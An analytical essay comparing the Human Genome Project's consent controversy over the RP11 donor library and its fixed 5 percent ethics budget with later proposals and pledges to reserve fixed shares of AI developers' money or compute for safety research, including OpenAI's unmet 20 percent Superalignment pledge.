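The first library, RP11, came from one of the men. De Jong's laboratory began distributing it in August 1997. Its fragments were large and covered almost the whole genome. By September 1998 the laboratory still had not finished the second library. Maynard Olson, who led a sequencing laboratory at the University of Washington, wrote that month of a "de facto drift away" from the mosaic. Project leaders were now planning to take 60 to 90 percent of the sequence from RP11 alone.

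On 20 September Collins emailed colleagues at NHGRI that he had felt uneasy since one of them "uncovered" the 10 percent wording. He noted that the 1996 guidance set no ceiling, and that "expect" did not strictly forbid going over 10 percent. "But how far can we push this?" he asked. The only way he could see to get new consent was to ask all the volunteers whether they objected, "and then holding our breath that none of them do".

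The surprise at the wording is odd, since the guidance required the funding agency to approve the form in advance. NHGRI's leaders had also received emails in July 1997 about another clause in the form, which asked donors to give up any claim to profits. Federal health officials thought that clause broke the rules on consent, and it had been removed by August, probably after RP11's donor had signed. Perhaps nobody at NHGRI had read the rest of the form closely, or perhaps they had read it and seen no problem because the plan was still to take 10 percent from each donor.

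### The decision in October 1998

In October Collins joined a conference call with de Jong, the chair of Roswell Park's IRB and other staff. According to a participant's handwritten notes, he told them that holding the library to 10 percent would devastate the project's momentum. The chair said the board would want to know the benefit of going faster. Collins replied that the reason was medical, to find as many genes as possible quickly and so understand disease. He has confirmed that he took part and that the notes seem correct, though he says he would not have used that phrasing.

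The board met on 27 October and voted unanimously against trying to find the ten men and ask them for new consent, so the project could use as much of RP11 as it liked. The board reasoned that an expectation was not a guarantee, and that looking for the men would be difficult and might expose the donor. It also said that delaying the genome would itself be unethical, because so many people stood to benefit from it.

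RP11 accounted for just over 74 percent of the draft published in 2001. The next table compares the 1996 guidance with what the project did.

| Guidance, August 1996 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| first sequence to come from several donors | several contributed, but one man supplied 74 percent |
| older libraries to contribute only small amounts | six of them supplied between 1.6 and 4.3 percent each |
| no new donors from laboratory staff | de Jong's own DNA, from older libraries, supplied over 9 percent |
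| funding agency to approve consent forms in advance | NHGRI was debating the Buffalo form's wording 18 months after recruitment began |
| no further contact with donors | nobody contacted them |

De Jong had given his own blood in 1993, when there were few rules. The guidance allowed laboratories to keep using older libraries if an IRB, the funding agency and the donor agreed. Undark reports that Collins did not know whether anyone had gone back to the family of the 19-year-old. The guidance may not have required it, since a footnote exempts libraries made from the DNA of people who had died or were anonymous.

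Undark asked several specialists to review the board's reasoning, and most were unimpressed. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor, pointed out that the 10 percent figure was a substantial part of what the form told donors about confidentiality. He would have started by checking whether the ten men were in the phone book. Paul Appelbaum, a Columbia specialist in medical ethics and law, thought any reasonable reader would have taken the sentence to state what the team intended to do. He also thought it odd for the head of the agency funding the research to speak directly to the chair of the board reviewing it. Collins agrees that this was unusual but denies pressuring the board.

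The board had a better argument than these critics allow. The 1996 guidance said that the first contact with donors "will be the only contact", partly to protect them, and asking the men again would have broken that rule. It might also have failed. Nobody knew which of the ten men had supplied the library, so a single refusal would have put all of it in doubt. Identifying the donor would have required taking new samples and comparing them with the sequence.

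Besides contacting the men or ignoring the limit, the board could have told the project to keep each donor to 10 percent and wait for more libraries. That would have been consistent with everything donors had been told, but very slow. De Jong's second library was unfinished more than a year after the first, and the 10 percent limit required at least ten donors.

### Was Celera the reason?

The people involved disagree about why the project relied on one donor. Collins told Undark that the main reason was technical. Some people have long stretches of DNA that others lack, so joining sequences from ten people would have caused more errors. Eric Green, then NHGRI's director, who joined Collins for the interview, agreed. NHGRI does not seem to have published a separate reply to the investigation.

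Robert Waterston, who ran one of the largest sequencing centres, remembers this as a minor consideration. He says the problem was time, because "We came into this crush with Celera". Two of his former colleagues also recall that there weren't enough libraries. Patrinos says, "We were panicking," and de Jong thinks the project did not want to lose the race.

Collins first told Undark that he did not recall Celera adding to the urgency. He later said everyone had been aware of the company, but it was "not the driving factor at all" in the project's decision to move fast. His account is hard to reconcile with emails from the time. Soon after Venter's announcement, a scientist at the University of Washington wrote of the "significant political advantages" of getting something out a year before him. In September 1998, an NHGRI official described Eric Lander as very depressed because he believed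 Venter would have a draft before the next summer.

Errors in joining sequences were probably a real problem, but in the 1998 documents that Undark quotes, Collins and the board talk about momentum and delay instead. Cost may also have been a reason, since de Jong thinks the scientists realised how much extra work and money ten libraries would take. But NHGRI's genome budget was about to grow by almost a third, so time was a tighter constraint than money.

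The race with Celera explains why the project stopped trying to catch up on the mosaic and would not wait for more libraries, but not why it had so few. The project was already behind before the race began. By the time Venter announced the company, RP11 had been in use for nine months and the second Buffalo library was still not ready. Waterston says there was no other library to go to. That was only just true, since Simon's group had finished its first library under the new rules by October 1998. The group also had the material for a second, but had heard that there was "no longer a great deal of interest" in new ones.

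### What it meant for the donor

Many of the specialists Undark consulted think the donor has probably not suffered concrete harm. Someone with a matching sample could identify him almost as easily from 7 percent of the sequence as from 70. But a larger percentage makes more information about his health public, and his was more than seven times what the consent form had led him to expect. Federal law did not give him broad protection from genetic discrimination until 2008.

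The published sequence also revealed information that the guidance had told laboratories not to record. A 2010 study in *Science* concluded that the donor had mixed African and European ancestry and would probably be identified as Black. The project itself disclosed his city when Lander said in a February 2001 interview, reported by Leff (2001), that the main contributor was "an anonymous guy from Buffalo, N.Y." Only ten men had volunteered there, so any of them who read this would have known there was a one in ten chance that he was the main contributor.

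Lander's remark shows that the project did not hide its reliance on one man, and its paper in *Nature* listed RP11's 74 percent in a table. But the paper did not mention the 10 percent wording or that four of the eight libraries in the table came from the same person, de Jong. Lander also said that the volunteers had given "fully informed consent". That was not true of the RP11 donor, who had been misinformed about how much of his DNA the project would use. Appelbaum thought that leaving these facts out of the paper was harder to defend than the original decision. Collins told Undark that it was always good in hindsight to be transparent, but that he did not think the issue was major enough to need much debate.

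Nobody has ever told the donor, whose DNA still makes up more than 70 percent of the most widely used versions of the human reference sequence. Collins and Green say the board's decision does not allow anyone to tell him. It may also now be impossible, because Roswell Park no longer has the consent forms and de Jong does not know where they are. Greely suggested that NIH might also worry about a lawsuit. *The Perverse Legacy of Participation in Human Genomic Research*, a 2024 opinion piece in Undark, accuses the institutions of compounding a deception to limit their liability. Patrinos thinks it would be a good idea to tell everybody what happened.

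### Why the budget held and the limit did not

The ethics budget and the 10 percent limit came under pressure in the same fiscal year. Redirecting the ethics money could have saved a month or two at most, while keeping to the limit might have delayed the draft by years. The budget was also backed by a statute, whereas the limit was set in a form that de Jong had written, and one local board could release the project from it at a single meeting.

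Some of the researchers NHGRI was funding with its ethics money were experts on consent. Undark does not mention anyone asking them or the project's ELSI advisers about RP11. By then, the advisers dealt only with research grants.

At least one senior scientist objected. In November 1998, Olson wrote to Collins that he was "deeply distressed" to hear the director of a major genome centre arguing that the consent form for RP11 "did not really mean what it said". He predicted that the issue would not go away, but Undark did not tell the full story until almost 26 years later.

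### Celera's donors

The 1996 guidance covered laboratories funded by NIH or DOE, so Celera could choose donors as it liked. Venter said in 2001 that some donors had come forward themselves and that the company had found others through newspaper advertisements and "outreach activities to ensure ethnic diversity". Celera picked five from a pool of 21, which was slightly larger than Roswell Park's pool, and it seems to have taken more trouble to make its pool diverse.

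Celera's best-known outside adviser on ethics was Arthur Caplan, the bioethicist who criticised the lack of privacy laws on the day of the White House announcement. According to Russo's *Negotiating the Human Genome* (2001), Caplan sat on both Celera's scientific advisory board and its IRB. The biographical note to Caplan's newspaper article calling for new legal protections (2000) describes him as a consultant both to Celera and to institutions with public genome funding.

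In a 2002 *New York Times* article, Caplan recalled that Venter had asked for his advice about donors four years earlier. Caplan recommended a cross-section of the main ethnic and racial groups, and thought that keeping the donors' names secret would discourage people from looking for links between their DNA and their personalities. Celera at least partly followed his advice on ethnic and racial diversity. But in 2002 Venter revealed that he was one of the five donors and that most of the sequence was his own.

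Caplan wrote that he had known this for more than a year and wished Venter had kept it to himself. In *A life decoded*, a review of Venter's autobiography, Caplan (2008) disclosed that the two had fought over the choice of samples, though he also considered Venter a friend. His position shows the limits of this kind of oversight. He could argue with Venter in private but could not or did not stop him, and the public went on believing that all the donors were anonymous volunteers.

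Venter gave curiosity as his reason. "How could one not want to know about one's own genome?" he said, as quoted in Progress Educational Trust's *Venter claims human genome is his own*. He had learned that he carried a gene variant associated with Alzheimer's disease and with problems processing fat, and had started taking drugs to lower his fat levels. Several scientists, including John Sulston, the former head of the Sanger Centre, thought the revelation hardly mattered. Others were disappointed that Celera had not kept its donors anonymous.

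Venter could not have been a new donor under the public project's rules, because its guidance advised against using the lead scientist. Yet he understood what he was agreeing to far better than the man in Buffalo did. Each side's sequence came mostly from one person, but only Celera's main donor, Venter, knew that his did. It is less clear what Celera told its other four donors.

There seems to be no public record of what Celera spent on ethics. It had an IRB and at least one prominent adviser, so it probably spent something, but it had no set-aside and did not have to publish what it spent. *The Sequence of the Human Genome* (2001), Celera's paper in *Science*, thanks Caplan for "advice and encouragement" and does not mention an ethics programme in its acknowledgements.

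### The Bermuda rules on data

The public project's commitment to free data predated Celera. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces it to biologists studying the worm *C. elegans*, who had shared unpublished data since the 1970s and 1980s to coordinate their work and catch mistakes. Two of them, Sulston and Waterston, later took up human sequencing. In February 1996 they proposed the same practice to about 50 scientists and officials at a meeting in Bermuda.

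Before the Bermuda Principles, NIH and DOE gave laboratories six months to release their data. Under the principles, large centres would automatically put any assembled stretch of more than 1,000 bases online, preferably daily, and send finished sequence to public databases immediately. This would help laboratories avoid sequencing the same DNA twice and stop the large centres from exploiting their data before anyone else could see it.

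Daily release was also a defence against patents, because a public sequence is much harder to claim as a new invention. In 1991 Venter, then at NIH, and his colleagues had sequenced fragments of hundreds of human genes, and NIH had applied to patent them. Watson hated the applications, and NIH dropped them in 1994, but by then several companies were seeking similar patents. Some companies, however, wanted open data. The drug company Merck paid Waterston's laboratory to release gene fragments within 48 hours, because it feared that its rivals' patents would block its research.

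Many at the meeting were uncomfortable with daily release. One participant said colleagues disliked "baring their soul on a nightly basis", since everyone would see their mistakes. Olson, who had no wish to patent anything, stayed away in protest and later said that a laboratory needed more than 24 hours just to check whether its machine was working. Venter and his colleague Mark Adams argued in *Science* against imposing daily release on every laboratory. The principles passed on a show of hands. The vote was unanimous according to official accounts, but Collins sounded less certain in his own notes, which include "I think we agreed".

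### Making laboratories comply

The vote had no legal force, so the funders had to turn it into policy. The Wellcome Trust made release a condition of its human sequencing grants in 1996. NIH added a similar condition to its pilot grants that April, requiring release "as rapidly as possible". NIH could not ban patents, because the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities patent inventions they make with federal money. Instead it discouraged patents on raw sequence and said it would monitor grantees, who seem to have complied.

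Germany was harder to persuade. Scientists in its genome programme could keep their data secret for six months, and the research ministry had promised eight companies privileged access for three months after that. In March 1997 Collins and Patrinos wrote to the ministry that if the restrictions continued, Germany would in effect not be taking part in the Human Genome Project. André Rosenthal, who led the German sequencing, threatened to turn down a grant worth about $12 million unless he could publish immediately. The ministry had lifted the restriction on sequencing data by early 1998. Japan, where a government agency held finished data for checking, also received a letter in March 1997, though a milder one. From October that year, a new head of its programme followed the Bermuda rules under an unwritten understanding.

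The rule hurt these countries more than it hurt the United States. An American scientist could publish a sequence and still apply for a patent on a gene within a year. Under most other countries' laws, publication immediately ruled out a patent, even for someone who had discovered what the gene did.

Compliance was inconsistent even among American grantees. Collins told Congress in June 1998 that publicly funded laboratories released their data within 24 hours, which was the policy but not always the practice. In 1997 some centres released data only once a quarter for technical reasons, and Maxson Jones and colleagues report similar difficulties in 1998. Quarterly release was no faster than the schedule Venter was then promising for Celera, though the public laboratories' data, unlike Celera's, was free for anyone to use.

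### Celera's terms

By 2001 Celera was offering much less than Venter had promised in 1998. Academic scientists could get its published sequence free, but only through the company's website or on a DVD. Commercial scientists who wanted to check the results had to sign an agreement first. The two sides had also discussed publishing together, but those talks failed.

The public project's openness also helped Celera, which gave the public laboratories no comparable help. Celera had read each part of the genome about five times on average. It then added enough public data to raise the average to about eight, so more than a third of the total came from the public laboratories. Lander also argued that Celera's published assembly depended on the public maps. He was not impartial, but Celera's own paper confirms that it used public data in both of its attempts at assembly.

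### Did competition strengthen the commitment?

Fear of companies' patents was one of the reasons for the Bermuda rules, so commercial competition helped produce them. Celera can't have been a reason, because the meeting took place more than two years before Venter announced the company. The worst fights over compliance were also over by then.

The effect of the race itself is less clear. During 1998 the project extended the rules from human DNA to all other species it was sequencing, and when China joined in 1999, its funders had to accept daily release. Maxson Jones and colleagues do not attribute either step to Celera. The project extended the rules to mice at the 1998 Bermuda meeting, before Venter's announcement.

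In 1998 Patrinos and others at DOE considered working with Celera on sequencing and analysis, but they dropped the idea after the Wellcome Trust's leaders found out. The plan might have included open access, but DOE would have been under pressure to compromise on that because Celera's business depended on selling early access to its data.

Even so, the race probably made the public project less likely to abandon free release. Once Celera was offering to sequence the genome for a tenth of the money, the best argument for continuing to pay for a public version was that everyone could use it. Restricting the data would have undermined that argument. It would also have kept laboratories in six countries from easily seeing each other's work, just when they were trying to speed up.

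In February 2001 the *New York Times* judged that the competition had "proved enormously beneficial overall", according to California Healthline's *Human Genome Rivalry Stirs Among Public, Private Teams*. This was fair for scientists who wanted free data quickly, because they had a public draft years before the original plan would have produced one. But the judgment came long before Undark told the story of the Buffalo consent form, and the man whose DNA made up most of that draft had no way of knowing that he had grounds for complaint.

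## The ethics share after 2003 and its copies in other programmes

NHGRI was still spending about 5 percent of its extramural research budget on ethics twenty years after the Human Genome Project ended. DOE, which had only promised to spend 3 percent, eventually closed its programme. Funders in several other countries also began paying for ethics research alongside the science, but few set a fixed percentage.

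### Two decades at 5 percent

NHGRI met the minimum ethics share by a slightly larger margin after the race with Celera than during it. The figures below come from *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*.

| Year | NHGRI extramural research ($m) | ELSI ($m) | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 391 | 21 | 5.4 |
| 2019 | 405 | 21 | 5.2 |
| 2020 | 430 | 22 | 5.1 |
| 2021 | 437 | 23 | 5.3 |

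The ELSI amounts are in whole millions, so each share could be off by about 0.1 percentage points, but none would fall noticeably below 5 percent.

Ethics spending reached $23.5 million in FY2023, according to NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program*. Whether this was again 5 percent depends on the base. It was 4.9 percent of the $481.3 million that NHGRI's *Congressional Justification FY 2025* reports for grants, training and contracts that year. Excluding $17.7 million in small-business grants raises the share to 5.1 percent, so NHGRI may calculate it that way. Ethics received 3.6 percent of the institute's whole budget, slightly less than the 3.9 percent in FY2003.

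The ethics share held steady, but the money bought less research over time. NHGRI spent $18.0 million on ethics in FY2003. It spent $18 million again in FY2013, according to *Reflecting On More Than Two Decades Of The ELSI Experiment* (Benowitz, 2014). Research costs had risen by then, and the price index in the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026) implies that the money bought about 28 percent less. NIH's whole budget lost 22 percent of its purchasing power over the same ten years, so most of the loss was not particular to ethics. The FY2003 amount would be worth about $33 million at FY2024 prices, well above the $23.5 million of FY2023.

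Over roughly the same period, the cost of sequencing DNA fell more than a million-fold (Howley, Haas and colleagues, *The expanding global genomics landscape*, 2025). The same grant now pays for far more sequencing, but not for a similar increase in legal or sociological research. If the need for ethics research depends on the amount of genetic data rather than the cost of producing it, 5 percent now meets much less of that need than it did in 1993.

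### The end of DOE's programme

DOE was still paying for ethics research in 2004, when it helped NHGRI and another NIH institute set up four university centres for ELSI research. It later closed its own grant programme. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* mentions the closure but gives no date or reason for it.

The 1993 Act, which bound NHGRI but not DOE, must have helped NHGRI's ethics programme survive, because NHGRI would have had to persuade Congress to change the law before ending the programme. But the two agencies also differed in other ways. NHGRI exists to fund genomics and continued to do so after 2003. DOE has many other responsibilities, and its genome budget was already falling by 2003, so 3 percent of it might soon have been a very small sum.

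DOE's programme also had few people to defend it, because one official ran it alongside other work. In 2000 the ELSI Research Planning and Evaluation Group recommended more staff and a joint planning group with NHGRI, but the joint group never formed. By contrast, NHGRI had four ELSI programme directors and a division for genomics and society by 2024.

### The budget fights of 2025 and 2026

The ethics share did not face a shrinking budget during the race with Celera, but it came close to facing one in 2025. In his FY2026 budget request, President Trump asked Congress to cut NIH by 40.6 percent and reduce its 24 research institutes and centres to eight. Genome research would have moved into a new National Institute of General Medical Sciences, according to AJMC (2025), a managed-care journal. The budget slide in *Director's Update* (Hutter, 2026), a presentation by NHGRI's acting director,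 has only a dash where the request for NHGRI should be.

The merger was probably a bigger threat to the ethics share than the cut. A 40 percent cut to NHGRI's FY2023 budget would have taken about $9.4 million from ethics, but NHGRI would still have had to spend 5 percent of its remaining budget on ethics. The merger would have abolished NHGRI, whose budget the law uses as the base for the share. Congress would then have had to decide whether the rule covered the whole new institute, only its genome research, or nothing.

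Congress rejected both proposals. It gave NHGRI $663.2 million for FY2026, slightly more than the $659.7 million in each of the two previous years. The President's FY2027 request gives NHGRI a separate budget again, but sets it at $620 million, 6.5 percent less than in FY2026. The same percentage cut to ethics funding at its FY2023 level would have been about $1.5 million.

Ethics researchers could still lose their grants under a flat budget. By November 2025 the administration had frozen or terminated nearly 2,500 NIH grants, 120 of them in genetics and genomics, according to *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*. Legal challenges later restored some of them. The count does not separate out ELSI grants, but a fixed share leaves them exposed to the same risk, because the 1993 Act requires NHGRI to make money available for ethics proposals without guaranteeing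 that researchers will keep the grants they win.

NHGRI now also pays for more of its grants in full at the start. Hutter (2026), in *Inside Extramural*, says this helps the institute spend its budget with fewer grants staff. Previously, a four-year project costing $400,000 a year took $400,000 from each year's budget. When the institute pays in advance, the full $1.6 million comes from the first year's budget, which leaves less for other new projects that year but frees money later. Across NIH, the Congressional Research Service reports 6,095 new competitive grants at the FY2025 funding level, compared with 10,086 in FY2024, although the total budget fell by less than 1 percent. If the ethics programme follows the same pattern, it could spend exactly 5 percent and still turn away many more applicants for a few years.

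NHGRI shows no sign of wanting to end the programme. In May 2026, while it was dropping targeted calls in other fields, it asked its advisory council to approve *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research (Clinical Trial Optional)* (2026), which would extend the main call for ethics proposals with only minor changes. But NHGRI's published ELSI totals run only to FY2023, so they do not show whether ethics received its full 5 percent during the upheaval.

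### Copies abroad

*From reading to writing genomes* calls the ELSI programme a template for research funders in the United States and abroad. Most funders that followed it supported similar research without setting aside a fixed percentage of their budgets for it. South Korea started an ELSI programme in 2001, and Britain's Economic and Social Research Council paid for a network of centres on genomics and society from 2002 to 2012. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*, which lists these and other programmes, gives a percentage for only two countries outside the United States.

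The first was the Netherlands, where in 2001 the government allocated €189 million to genomics and earmarked 4 percent, or about €7.6 million, for research on its ethical, social, economic, psychological and legal aspects. The money also paid for a new body to run the field, the Netherlands Genomics Initiative. In 2004 the initiative allocated 5 percent of its budget to research on genomics and society. Some of this went to projects proposed by researchers, and the rest to a new Centre for Society and Genomics, which housed about 50 projects.

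From 2002 to 2014, Norway's research council ran a separate programme that funded research on the ethical, legal and social aspects of biotechnology, nanotechnology and neurotechnology. Since 2014 it has also funded this research through its large science programmes. Two of these, BIOTEK2021 for biotechnology and NANO2021 for nanotechnology, each allocated between 2 and 5 percent of their funding to it.

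| Programme | Share | Base | What held it in place | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHGRI | at least 5 percent | extramural research, in practice | the 1993 Act | still law in 2026 |
| DOE | 3 percent | genome research funds | the department's promise | closed some time after 2004 |
| Dutch government, 2001 | 4 percent | €189 million for genomics | a budget decision | 5 percent from 2004 |
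| Netherlands Genomics Initiative, 2004 | 5 percent | the initiative's budget | the initiative's own decision | paid for a research centre; later history unclear |
| Norway, from 2014 | 2 to 5 percent | two science programmes | research council policy | still running in 2022 |

Genome Canada, a non-profit body that the federal government partly funds, requires each of its large applied research projects to include work on the ethical, environmental, economic, legal and social aspects of the science, and to name someone to lead it. A project cannot drop ethics altogether, but it can spend very little on it because the rule sets no percentage. An agency with a fixed share must spend the money, but may leave many of its biggest projects without any ethics work.

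The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates federal research on extremely small materials and devices, is sometimes mentioned as another copy. Congress passed a law in 2003 calling for "integrating research on societal, ethical, and environmental concerns" with the technical work. *A conjunctural analysis of the origins of 'embedded ELSI'* (Karabin, Adsit-Morris and colleagues, 2024) quotes this wording but gives no percentage, so the initiative is not evidence about fixed shares.

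### From separate ethics to built-in ethics

The nanotechnology law reflected a wider change in how funders approached ethics research. In the 1990s the European Union, like the United States, treated it as a separate subject. The EU's research programme for 1994 to 1998 introduced the label ELSA (ethical, legal and social aspects) and used it for studies, public dialogues and education that it funded. By the time of Horizon 2020, the EU's main research programme until 2020, the label was "responsible research and innovation". This was meant to run through the whole programme and covered public engagement, open access to results, gender and science education as well as ethics.

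Supporters of this approach, known as integration, want scientists to hear ethical questions while they can still change their plans. The philosopher Philip Kitcher criticised the American ELSI programme for doing too little of this. According to *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument*, he objected that the programme studied the social consequences of genome research when it should have helped to steer the research. NHGRI came to a similar view as genomics moved into hospitals. Jean McEwen, one of the ELSI programme's directors, told Benowitz that the institute wanted to study problems "in real time as these situations are happening". NHGRI began to require applicants for some of its large medical programmes to include an ELSI component.

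Karabin and colleagues trace this embedded form of ethics research to a $30 million study of screening for hereditary haemochromatosis, a genetic disorder in which the body stores too much iron. Effective treatment was available, so mass genetic testing seemed easy to justify. In 1997 the ELSI programme and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention held a workshop on such testing, where experts unanimously decided it was too early to recommend screening everyone. NIH then commissioned the study, which ran from 2000 to 2006.

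NIH specified in its call for proposals what the ethics researchers would ask, how they would ask it and when. They were to ask people whether they found screening acceptable, whether they had suffered discrimination, and how the results affected them and their families. The surveys left out people who might have refused to be screened, and the researchers could not question whether the study should go ahead. Most people surveyed accepted screening and none reported discrimination, which the scientists took as support for using genetic tests more widely.

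Karabin and colleagues conclude that embedding narrowed ethics research to questions that would help genomics reach patients. They see this as part of a longer struggle over what the ELSI programme could study. Citing earlier accounts, they report that Collins and his staff vetoed the behavioural genetics anthology in 1996 on the grounds that the genome project had nothing to do with race or behavioural genetics.

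They are right about the narrowing, but the screening study did not simply promote genetic tests. Medical bodies recommended against screening the general population, partly because the evidence on benefits was inconclusive and partly over concerns about cost, insurance and the psychological effects of the results. Still, the broadest question, whether to screen at all, came up at a workshop before the ethics researchers joined the study, which fits the narrowing they describe.

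Kitcher's second criticism was that researchers inside the genome project could not be truly independent of it. Both criticisms are hard to satisfy at once, because ethicists who work in a scientist's team have a better chance of changing an experiment but also depend on that scientist's goodwill. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* lists unequal power and lack of time among the obstacles to such collaborations. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance* favours independence, proposing that 5 percent of all funding for research on geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) should go to independent ethics research.

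Integration can also make a fixed share harder to check. When an ethicist's salary is part of a hospital study's budget, someone has to decide how much of that study counts as ethics. NHGRI has largely avoided this problem by keeping most of its ethics research separate. In FY2023, 71 percent of the $23.5 million in ELSI money went to researchers' own proposals, including those for training, and at most $1.0 million went to embedded research. Norway's research council placed the ethics work inside its science programmes but still gave it a percentage.

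### What the survivors have in common

The programmes known to have lasted were attached to science that governments kept funding. NHGRI still had a genome budget after 2003, Norway's research council was still paying for biotechnology and nanotechnology in 2022, and Genome Canada was still funding large projects in 2025. Only NHGRI's share is known to be required by law, so a programme may not need a statute to last. All three funders had also made ethics part of their ordinary grant-making, with staff, rules or regular calls for proposals, so an official who wanted to end any of these programmes would have had to dismantle something that researchers relied on.

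This comparison rests on very few cases, with documented percentages from only three countries. Every body that set a share was a public research funder, and no share was above 5 percent. NHGRI is the only funder with a record of more than thirty years, and DOE is the only one known to have stopped. The comparison probably also makes fixed shares look better than they are, because funders usually announce new ethics programmes but have little reason to publicise it when one lapses.

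## Fixed shares for AI safety: proposals and pledges

Researchers have asked AI developers to put between a quarter and a third of their resources into safety. OpenAI promised a fifth in July 2023 but never came close to delivering it, according to six people who knew its safety team's work. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research computing in one week of July 2026.

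Some of these are shares of money, and others are shares of compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. A frontier developer divides its compute among serving customers, making its models more capable and making them safer. Compute can be used to run experiments but not to pay salaries, so a company could give safety a quarter of its compute and still employ very few people to use it.

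### One third of research budgets

The highest of these figures comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets on safety and ethical use. Its 25 authors included two pioneers of modern AI and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, and *Science* published it in May 2024. The proposal covers both governments and companies, so a similar rule in the 1990s would have applied to Celera as well as to NIH.

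The paper lists nine kinds of work that would count. Five aim to make AI systems themselves safer, for example by finding out how they reach decisions or stopping them from behaving unpredictably in new situations. The other four would help people govern AI or limit the damage when something goes wrong, and include tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking. Only one of the nine, on reducing bias and accounting for the values of different populations, looks much like ELSI research. Some of the others would also improve a company's products, since customers want AI that behaves predictably. A company might therefore already be doing work that it could count.

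The only stated reason for choosing a third was that it would be comparable to spending on making AI systems more capable. That is only roughly right, because if the other two-thirds all went to capabilities, safety would get half as much. As with Watson's 3 percent, nobody seems to have listed the necessary studies and added up their cost.

Bengio and colleagues also did not propose a way to enforce the share. They wanted tough rules elsewhere, including outside audits, legal liability and government powers to halt the development of dangerous systems. Developers would also have to make a "safety case", a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system's risks are acceptable. Most of these measures are gates or could lead to one. Bengio and colleagues borrowed the safety case from aviation, medical devices and defence software, but did not mention the genome project's ethics share, an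 obvious precedent for their one-third.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

Three months earlier, on 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) a team that would try to solve the problem of controlling superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans, within four years. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who ran its work on alignment, which means getting AI to do what people intend. OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of "the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over those four years.

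This purpose was narrower than the nine areas in the one-third proposal. OpenAI described its work on the safety of ChatGPT and other current models as additional. But the compute was for work on the problem, not just for the new team. OpenAI expected many other teams to contribute, so it could have counted their work towards the 20 percent, which made the promise harder to check.

The words "to date" also fixed the base at the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. A South China Morning Post headline described the pledge as a fifth of OpenAI's compute power, which sounds like a share that would grow with the company. Leike said that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). That was true in 2023, but the amount would soon be a small share of the total if OpenAI kept buying chips.

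Suppose the company has 100 units of compute in the first year and triples its total each year. Bengio and colleagues reported that investment in training the most advanced models was growing at about that rate. After three triplings the company has 2,700 units, and the promised 20 are 0.7 percent of the total.

OpenAI never told the team how to spread the 20 percent over four years, according to a source quoted in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). The pledge might have meant 20 percent each year or 5 percent each year. The next table compares both readings with a share that grows with the company.

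| Year | Total compute | 20 units every year | 5 units every year | 20 percent of the current total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20.0% | 5.0% | 20 units |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% | 60 units |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 180 units |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 540 units |

A growing share would provide 800 units of compute over the four years. OpenAI's promise would provide 80 under the more generous reading and 20 under the other. The source also mentioned a third possibility, in which the team would get 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

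The genome project's budget grew more slowly, but freezing the base would still have greatly reduced ethics funding. If NHGRI had promised 5 percent of its FY1990 genome budget each year, its ethics program would have received $3.0 million in FY2003 instead of $18.0 million.

OpenAI's real growth rate may have differed from the one in the table, but it was certainly fast. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, up from a smaller share a year earlier. A frozen base does have the advantage that a company knows in advance roughly how much it is promising. It would also protect safety research if the company had to give up some of its chips, though that was unlikely in 2023.

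### What OpenAI delivered

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, that it had never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The company reviewed its compute budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between reviews, but senior managers routinely turned down this team's requests.

It did publish some research, including a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. A source told Kahn that it had to hold back on more ambitious ideas because it lacked compute.

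The team had to bargain for compute that OpenAI had publicly promised. Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back. Sutskever stopped working at the company, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

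Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved the remaining members to other jobs. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They put more emphasis on testing models already in development than on theoretical work to make future models safe, which had been much of the team's purpose.

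The sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, but Leike confirmed the shortage under his own name. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. It could have argued that it still had three years to deliver the compute, or that other teams' work counted. No outsider could have checked either claim, because OpenAI had never explained how it would calculate the 20 percent.

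### Safety shares as a way to slow AI

In 2026 the debate turned to slowing AI down. According to IFP, a US think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers called on the US government in July to build the capacity to "pace" AI research that AI systems increasingly do themselves. Requiring companies to use a minimum share of their chips for safety can help slow this research, because those chips can't make models more capable at the same time.

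In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggested that the government could require each company to use, for example, at least 70 percent of its compute for customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capabilities research. Auditors with extensive access to the companies would check the figures, and the government would adjust the minimums as models improved.

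One proposal would spare auditors from having to decide which projects count as safety. The company would have to publish all the code and results from its safety compute, with limited exceptions, so if it disguised capability research as safety, it would be giving that research away to its rivals. A company might still accept that loss or label useless work as safety, but auditors would find it easier to check whether work had been published than to judge whether it counted as safety.

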